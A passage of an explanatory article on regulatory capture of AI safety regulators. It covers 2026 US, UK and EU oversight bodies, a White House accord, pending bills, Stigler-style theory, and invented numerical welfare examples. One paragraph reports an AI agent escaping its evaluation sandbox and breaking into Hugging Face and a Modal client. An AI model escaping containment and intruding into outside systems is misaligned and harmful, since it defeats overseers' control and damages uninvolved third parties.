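# Industry influence over AI safety regulators

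## Who oversees AI safety and what tools they have

Since 2023, the United States, Britain and the European Union have created public bodies to check whether the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are safe. A few companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. AI laws call these companies developers. The most capable models of their time are called frontier models, and statutes usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train them or by the developer's revenue.

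Industry influence over AI safety regulators is the effect developers have on the regulators' rules, budgets, staff and decisions. Some of it is ordinary and useful, because nobody knows a model as well as the company that trained it. It becomes regulatory capture when it leads to policy against the public interest. The danger of capture is greater than usual in AI because so much of the expertise is in industry. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most of the researchers able to evaluate a frontier system work for the companies building one.

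### Why developers do too little safety work on their own

AI developers have to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them against theft, and sometimes delay a release to fix a fault. The developer pays for this safety work but gets only some of the benefit, through fewer accidents, more trust from customers and a smaller risk of lawsuits. The rest goes to people who have no dealings with the company. Economists call this effect on outsiders an externality, and they expect a company to do too little of anything whose benefits mostly go to others.

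In July 2026, during an internal evaluation, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, and that the agent also compromised a client of another firm, Modal. OpenAI ran the test for its own purposes, but part of the harm fell on companies that had no say in how it was run. One incident cannot show how much of the harm usually falls on others, and OpenAI suffered too, at least from bad publicity.

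A small example with invented numbers illustrates the gap. A developer that makes *s* units of safety effort bears a cost of s²/2. Each unit costs more than the last, so the second costs 1.5 and the tenth costs 9.5. Each unit brings a benefit of 2 to the developer and 8 to other people.

The developer's net benefit from effort *s* is 2*s* − *s*²/2. At level *s*, the developer gains 2 per unit from a little more effort, which costs *s* per unit, so it stops at *s* = 2. Each unit is worth 10 to society as a whole, so society's net benefit is 10*s* − *s*²/2, which is highest at *s* = 10.

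| | Developer's choice (s = 2) | Best for society (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the effort | 2 | 50 |
| Benefit to the developer | 4 | 20 |
| Developer's balance | 2 | −30 |
| Benefit to others | 16 | 80 |
| Social welfare | 18 | 50 |

Moving from 2 to 10 gives other people 64 and takes 32 from the developer. Society gains 32 overall, but the developer has a strong reason to resist. The example makes the overseer's job easier by assuming that the 2 and the 8 are known. A real overseer knows neither, and much of what it can learn about them comes from the developer.

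Courts can close part of the gap without a regulator. Suppose the law made the developer pay for half the harm its neglect does to others. Each unit of effort would then save it 4 in damages on top of the 2 it already gains. It would choose s = 6, and social welfare would be 42. The Trump administration relies on this kind of remedy. Scott Kupor, a senior official on the White House's AI task force, pointed to existing product-liability law in an interview that MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarizes. But liability works worst for the largest harms. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never trace it to a particular model.

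### Standards, enforcement and subsidies

A government that wants more than s = 2 can require the effort or pay for it.

A **safety standard** is a minimum level of safety effort that a developer must meet. If the standard is law, a developer that falls short faces a penalty. In the example, the ideal standard would be a legal minimum of s = 10. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a procedural standard. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks, but lets them decide how demanding the plan is.

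**Enforcement** means inspecting, finding violations and punishing them. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Developers care about the expected penalty, which is the punishment multiplied by the chance that the government catches and punishes the violation. If that chance is one in ten, the expected penalty for a $1 million fine is $100,000. The power to block a model is also a form of enforcement, and it can work before any harm has happened.

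A **safety subsidy** is public money paid for safety work or on the condition that the recipient does it. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to find out whether existing grant programs could support applicants who build AI tools for detecting software vulnerabilities (Akin, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, 2026).

A **capability subsidy** is public money, a loan guarantee, or a cheap input such as computing power or energy that helps a developer build more powerful models. Virginia, for instance, exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment, which lowers the cost of computing without funding safety work. Some support is hard to classify. Free computing time is a safety subsidy if the developer may use it only for testing, but a capability subsidy if the developer can train its next model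 with it.

### The overseers in December 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US body that tests frontier models. The Biden administration launched it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Congress has never formally authorized it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out, so its remit depends on the executive branch. CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements with their developers and, Hatheway writes, concentrates on national security risks. It cannot demand access to a model, stop a release or fine anyone.

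A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have written CAISI into law with $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, though its guidelines would have stayed voluntary. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, but its July text does not mention CAISI. The forum post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* notes this omission and two recent departures from the center.

Other federal agencies also have a role. Under the June executive order, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. A group of agencies that includes the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA) had until August to set up a classified process for deciding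 which models the order covers. The White House also had developers comment on its draft of the accompanying standards. According to Lau and colleagues, no draft was public at the end of July.

The US government can stop a model. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. It seems to have used export control law, since the standoff ended when the administration lifted export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress did not design export controls for judging whether a model is safe, and the administration made the decision without a safety standard that anyone could check it against.

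The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the British government's science and technology department. It has more technical staff than most of its counterparts and publishes research on model risks. But like CAISI, it tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to compel access or stop a release.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can draw on the broadest legal powers. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from those models and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and take models off the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover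 only models offered in the EU.

In the United States, the binding rules on frontier safety come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. The state attorney general can sue for civil penalties, but neither law lets the state test a model or block its release. Both laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. The June federal draft had no such limit, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think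 tank, sees signs of an emerging consensus on regulating through published safety plans.

### The White House accord and the SI Force

The administration's own answer to calls for regulation is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names four chief executives among the signatories: Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk also signed. Under the accord each company should have four layers of control:

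1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, above all for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep the model from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls from outside;
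4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the text acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The Indian newspaper Business Standard noted that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to work out standards among themselves. Each developer can therefore choose its own auditor. One possible route to enforcement is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public. It might have a case against a company that announced an audit and never held one, but this administration is unlikely to bring such a case, given its stated preference for self-policing.

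Five days after the signing Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its formal task is to make sure that the country "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of Americans, in that order. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* names its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence
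- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, under secretary of defense for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management and vice chair of the Force

They report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Force is also due to deliver a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by the start of February 2027. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but objected that nobody yet knew what authority the role carried, including whether Clayton could set safety standards or review models.

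The Force has since met representatives of the signatories, on 3 December, and the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. These terms come from a White House statement, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), that mentions no consequence for missing a deadline. Kupor had said in October that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work, and that officials should be able to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. The Force has not yet announced how it would do either.

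### Three bills in Congress

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and a September poll found that 64 percent of Americans think AI has been developing too fast. Even so, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that the three leading proposals would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

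| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, whose approval a developer needs before release | Commerce Secretary |

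An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to assess developers. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development would have to retain one. The IVO would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That clause matters after the events of June because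 it would limit the executive branch as well as developers.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version barred states from adding their own obligations on these subjects, but the revision preempts only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the revision also adds audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on. In late November, Broadband Breakfast could find only a summary of the revision, not its text (*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Trahan's bill remains the lightest of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

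Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the senator's news release, carried by Targeted News Service. It would set up full licensing, keeping a model off the market until the regulator approved it, whereas the FRONTIER bill would let a model go on sale unless the Secretary stepped in. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore hold models up under MONITOR and let them through under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues see MONITOR as in effect formalizing what the Trump administration already does, though that fits oddly with a June order that disclaims licensing.

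The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government staff would test models before companies used them, even internally, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so in the numerical example the developer would bear part of the 8. CAISI, which has no binding powers today, could require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues take this to mean that CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would receive emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

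Two narrower bills would put other agencies in charge. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the NSA 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine a covered model before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway, so the review's effectiveness would depend on whether the NSA had enough qualified people to finish in time.

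## What counts as regulatory capture

Each of these bills would give a regulator real power over developers, and people on opposite sides of the argument already complain of regulatory capture. Some mean that the biggest companies want strict rules to keep out smaller competitors. Others mean that companies get rules weakened, delayed or dropped. Both can happen, but people worried about the first will want lighter rules, while people worried about the second will want stricter ones.

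### Stigler's theory

The idea that an industry might want regulation owes most to the economist George Stigler. In 1971 Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, rejected the common view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it works mostly for their benefit. A government can tax and compel, which no company can do, and an industry might ask it to use those powers in four ways:

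1. to pay the industry a subsidy;
2. to keep out new rivals, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did by not admitting a single new trunk airline after 1938;
3. to hold back substitutes and promote complements (butter producers want less margarine and more bread);
4. to fix prices.

Stigler thought that industries usually prefer rules to cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the cash. American quotas on imported oil cost consumers $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. A payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

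Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railroads on short hauls but much less on long ones. If railroads influenced the limits, states where freight travelled far by rail should have set higher limits. Stigler found that they did. Limits were also higher in states with more trucks on farms and in states with better roads. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

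That is good evidence that railroads mattered, but the result for roads also fits the public-interest explanation Stigler wanted to displace, that the government was protecting its highways. The railroads' role was clearest in Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A retrospective in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the article, starting with overclaiming. Stigler acknowledged that some rules hurt the industry they apply to, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but held that his theory explained those too. A theory that explains both the rules that help an industry and the rules that hurt it is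 hard to refute with any single rule.

Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, accepted Stigler's basic insight but made a weaker claim. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes his view that a rule can make people safer and still favor large companies. The United States requires proof that new drugs are safe and effective, and large manufacturers can bear that cost more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost led many small banks to leave the market.

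### A definition with two conditions

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that is against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad policies that no company influenced and good policies that companies persuaded governments to adopt. The definition covers companies weakening rules or turning them against rivals, and it applies to enforcement and the design of institutions as well as the text of laws.

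Both conditions are hard to establish. Even people who work on AI policy disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them, who named 14 different goals for regulation. Fifteen wanted to prevent harm, but the goals also included innovation, competitiveness, privacy and legal certainty. Someone may blame incumbents for a strict safety standard if they put innovation first, or for a lenient one if they put safety first.

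The numerical example shows why the outcome alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose a regulator cares about social welfare but also gives some extra weight to the developer's profit. Call this the capture weight, λ. The regulator sets the level of effort *s* that maximizes

(10*s* − *s*²/2) + λ(2*s* − *s*²/2).

The first bracket is social welfare and the second is the developer's profit. The maximum is at *s* = (10 + 2λ)/(1 + λ). If λ is 0, the standard is 10, the best level for society. If λ is 1, the regulator in effect counts the developer's profit twice and sets the standard at 6. As λ grows, the standard falls toward 2, the level the developer would have chosen with no regulator.

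A regulator with a capture weight of zero would also set the standard at 6 if it wrongly believed that each unit of effort is worth 4 to other people when it is really worth 8, because it would add the 4 to the developer's own 2. The two regulators look the same from outside, so telling them apart requires finding out what the second one believed and where the belief came from. If it came from the developer, both of Wei and colleagues' conditions are met, even though the regulator never meant to favor anyone.

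The second condition also requires judging what the regulator would have done without the influence, since lack of money, pressure from other politicians or conviction can produce a weak rule too. Much of the influence happens in private, which is why Wei and colleagues relied on interviews. One interviewee noted that companies can support people who already agree with them, without paying anyone to change their mind. An official who reads such a person's work may adopt the company's view without any contact with the company.

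### Strong and weak capture

Older work on capture defines it differently. In his 2006 review of the economic literature, Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a narrow sense, in which regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them, from a broad one, in which special interests affect any kind of state intervention. The broad sense covers legislatures and tax policy as well as regulators. It does not require that the public be harmed, so it would include much ordinary lobbying.

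In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss distinguish between weak and strong capture. Capture is weak when industry influence makes regulation less useful but the public is still better off than with no regulation. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency.

In the example, a standard of 6 where 10 would be best is weak capture. Social welfare is 42 instead of 50, but it would be 18 with no standard. If the same rule also required an expensive license that drove smaller companies out of business, and the resulting higher prices and lost products reduced welfare by 30, welfare would fall to 12. That is below the 18 of an unregulated market, so the capture would be strong.

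The usual remedy for weak capture is to repair the regulator, while strong capture can justify abolishing it. Anyone who cites capture as a reason to have no AI regulator therefore has to show that the capture would be strong, and evidence that companies influenced a rule or like it is not enough to show that.

### What is not capture

Bribery can lead to regulatory capture, but most of the influence that worries AI policy researchers is legal. Wei and colleagues left bribes and private threats out of their discussion because they considered these less relevant to the United States.

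**Expert advice** is harder to classify, because the same person can give useful and self-serving information in the same conversation. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials with a background in fighting cybercrime. The witnesses mixed real expertise with points that suited the exchange. Such advice is least dangerous when the regulator has staff who can check it, or can ask an equally qualified person with no stake in the answer.

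**Control by politicians** can push a regulator in any direction, including against the industry. The administration that suspended Anthropic's models in June also removed a director of CAISI over ties to Anthropic. Supporters can call that removal a defense against capture, while critics can call it political interference. It is evidence of industry capture only if other companies pushed for it. An agency that answers closely to a president can also be captured indirectly, since a company may find it easier to persuade the White House than the agency's staff.

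A rule that benefits an industry may also benefit everyone else. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models a market in which one company builds a general AI model and another adapts it for a particular use. In this market, badly formulated minimum requirements can lower overall safety, because the first company does less on safety when the law makes the second do more. Better-designed rules raise safety and leave both companies better off. A company that supports such a rule is acting in its own interest, but the public gains too, so this is not capture. The result is theoretical, so it shows that such rules are possible but not how common they are.

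### Is AI unusually open to capture?

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI is unusually vulnerable to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

Fast change does help companies in one way, because a rule written for one generation of models may not fit the next, and officials need developers to explain what is different. But it also makes the rules that favor companies outdated, so a developer that has won a concession may have to win it again. And it produces incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which draw public attention. Stigler's theory assumes that following each separate issue takes voters too much effort, so it fits less well when an issue gets heavy news coverage.

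The premise about information is the strongest. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies withholding facts about their training data, and one pointed out that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Part of this information gap comes from the law. A drug company has to submit its trial data to the Food and Drug Administration, whereas CAISI sees only what developers agree to show it. Legislators can narrow the gap, as the EU has done, but finding staff who understand what the companies hand over takes longer.

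A few companies with concentrated resources can organize easily, but the many people who would benefit from a stricter standard are scattered. However, AI companies often want different things. Anthropic has asked for mandatory testing, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would fund candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation. This division at least gives politicians two sets of informed arguments, though it doesn't protect against industry influence on matters where the companies agree, such as cheap electricity.

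Banks and drug companies also have money and private information, so none of the three conditions is unique to AI. The claim that AI is *unusually* open to capture is most convincing for the United States, where testing is still voluntary.

Safety work itself can become a means of influence. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that companies can use evaluations, and techniques for making models behave as intended, to draw regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. They called this "anti-regulatory AI". Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees similarly feared that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House that year, would set the agenda for later regulation.

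California's SB 53 made publishing safety plans, which had begun as a voluntary practice, a legal duty. That gave the public more than a promise, but it kept the industry's format, in which developers write their own plans. Whether this counts as capture depends on what the state would have passed otherwise, which might have been a stricter law or no law.

### Two attempts to observe it

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, and think-tank and advocacy experts, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

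| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing power that shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favorable ones | 9 |
| Status | Deference to technical experts and well-known executives | 7 |
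| Media capture | Sponsored content and ties to journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, invitations and favors | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Each of the remaining channels, including the revolving door and influence over private auditors, came up in three to six interviews. Most interviewees worried about rules that are too weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using policy against competitors. Most did not think US AI policy was captured at the time.

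The table counts how many people thought a channel was important, which may differ from how much the channel changed any policy. Interviewees may also name subtle influence more readily when an interview begins with a list of its forms. The sample was small and not random. Few interviewees talked about enforcement, probably because there were hardly any AI rules to enforce in early 2024. The study is useful for showing where informed observers would look for industry influence.

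In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of capture in five groups and checked 100 news articles for them. The patterns include lobbying, the revolving door, "hyping technologies" and breaking existing laws. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection the researchers had built up in a discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

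The study found 249 instances of industry influence. Eleven articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and attempts to get around the law. Nearly half of the articles also contained an argument used to justify the influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

How often a pattern appeared depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection and 3 percent of the Reuters sample, and the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. Two people read each article. At first they chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 articles and had no pattern in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to reach a consensus, but another pair of readers might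 well arrive at a total other than 249.

A more basic problem is that many of the 27 patterns are not capture as Wei and colleagues define it. A company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily influenced a policymaker, and sponsoring a conference may influence people without leading to bad policy. The AI Accountability Lab, the research group behind the study, refers to "cases fitting capture patterns" in its summary, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. That wording is more accurate than calling the 249 cases captures. Birhane and colleagues write that their results do not address causal effects on regulation.

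Neither the interviews nor the articles compare actual policy with what it would have been without the companies' involvement. To show capture, a study would need, for example, to compare similar rules drafted with more and with less industry access, or to compare successive drafts of one set of rules with what companies asked for.

### Companies that ask for regulation

The hardest case to classify is a company that asks for rules on itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on the weekend of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He mentioned that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of regulatory capture. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a three-step plan. First, outside evaluators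 would work inside every leading company with the same access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, under an antitrust waiver. Then the United States would seek some coordination with China.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company endorsed the essay within two days. The newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that OpenAI also committed to admitting independent evaluators. Trump refused, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Stigler would have answered that they seek regulation that would bankrupt other companies.

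David Sacks, a venture capitalist who chairs the president's council of science advisers, has directly alleged regulatory capture. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI czar, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). In August 2026 he called a proposed body for testing models before release "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes the remarks at length.

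Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post in which Sacks replied "go ahead" to the September essay. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like, and that fear of lawsuits and their customers' wishes already give them reason to. He said they should stop pretending that they need a cartel exempt from antitrust law, or evaluators of disputed independence to police companies that are not even at the frontier. If they did not slow down on their own, he wrote, that would show the proposal to be another bid for regulatory capture.

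*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in *The American Conservative*, argues that incumbents might gain from the new obligations because only established companies could afford them. It adds that openly released models, which anyone can download and run, may be the most serious long-term competition for Anthropic and OpenAI.

The opposing argument is that no company can slow down alone, because its customers and investors would move to a rival that did not. Amodei's essay made this point by favoring regulation that also covers companies unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. Sacks's reply does not fully answer it. Two companies racing each other would still face pressure not to slow down. Sacks suggests that they agree not to build superintelligence, but antitrust law exists to examine such agreements between competitors.

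The running example shows why a developer's refusal to go first proves little. Two identical developers each choose between 2 and 6 units of effort. Going to 6 lowers a developer's balance by 8, from 2 to −6. If only one developer goes to 6, the other also takes customers worth 10 from it.

| | Going to 6 alone | A rule that binds both |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | 18 | 8 |
| Gain to other people | 32 | 64 |

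Sacks's test cannot distinguish a developer that sincerely wants the rule from one that wants it in order to shut down smaller rivals. Suppose the first developer values a benefit to strangers at a quarter of a benefit to itself. If it moves alone, it counts the strangers' gain of 32 as 8, which is less than its cost of 18, so it will not move alone. Under the rule, it counts their gain of 64 as 16, which is more than its cost of 8, so it asks for the rule. The second developer cares nothing for strangers but expects to gain customers worth 10 from the rivals that the rule shuts down. It also refuses to move alone, and it asks for the rule because the gain of 10 exceeds the cost of 8.

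The economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" describes rules that have both moral and self-interested supporters. In his example, Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted it because it closed their legal competition for a day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison explains how a rule gets enough support to pass, but it does not show that the rule is bad, since a Sunday ban might reduce drinking even if bootleggers profit from it.

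For the same reason, arguing about whether Amodei is sincere does not help much. Albergotti thinks Anthropic's leaders are sincere. Liron Shapira, a critic he quotes, agrees that the company's staff are genuinely worried but says the company also benefits from presenting safety as a problem. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant the concern but still objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

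Accusations of capture can also be self-interested. The forum post *reverse regulatory capture* describes industry interests that allege capture to prevent regulation, and Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some of the corporate voices that had made the charge by 2024.

The dispute continued on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, mandatory testing with a government power to block, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The next day, Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) attacked the proposal as a way to put the whole industry under evaluators connected to Anthropic.

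Several kinds of evidence could separate the two readings. One is what a company does against its own commercial interest. Amodei reported that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. A company interested only in excluding rivals would have no reason to do that, except perhaps for its reputation. But a six-week delay does less harm to a leader than to a developer in third or fourth place, so a delay by one of those would be more persuasive.

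The design of the proposed rule is more informative. A rule that requires only what the proposer already does burdens everyone else but not the proposer. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said this motivates large companies. A power to block training runs and internal use would restrain Anthropic as well.

Thresholds matter for the same reason. The revenue and spending thresholds in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would exempt start-ups. A speed limit could help or hurt the leading companies. It would preserve the leader's advantage if every company could improve only at a fixed rate, but a limit on automated AI research should hurt the leaders most, since by Sacks's own account they claim this research widens their lead.

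Some older arguments against the exclusion reading have weakened. In 2024 one interviewee told Wei and colleagues that AI companies were not trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet made the technology profitable. Anthropic has since reported profitable quarters and sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so it now has much more to protect. Another interviewee's argument still has force. Where training a model costs billions of dollars, the expense keeps out most newcomers even without regulation.

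Share prices offer a further test. If investors expect a licensing law to protect Anthropic from competition, its shares should rise when such a law becomes more likely, and those of smaller AI companies should fall. A rise in Anthropic's shares alone would be ambiguous, because investors might instead expect the law to reduce accidents.

The most direct evidence would be what companies ask for in private once officials start drafting rules. Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that supported AI regulation in public were much less supportive in private. A company that wanted to shut out rivals would probably press for strict licensing in private too, while one that wanted only the credit for supporting regulation would try to weaken it.

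## How lobbying changes safety rules

Companies usually make private requests to officials through lobbyists, whom they pay to influence policy. Researchers disagree about how lobbyists get results. Lobbyists may buy favor, do officials' work for them, or sell access to people they know. A limit on campaign donations would weaken the first method but have little effect on the other two.

### Favor, labor or access

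Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's *Protection for Sale* (1994), a paper about import tariffs, introduced the standard model of how industries buy favorable policy. Each organized industry offers the government a contribution that depends on the policy it adopts. The government then picks the policy that maximizes a weighted sum of contributions and social welfare. The model predicts that industries that organize and pay will get better treatment than those that do not, and that contributions from donors with opposite aims will partly cancel out.

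Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested the model on American trade barriers in 1999. Organized industries did get more protection, as the model predicts, but the effect was small. The estimates implied that the government valued a dollar of public welfare at least 50 times as much as a dollar of contributions.

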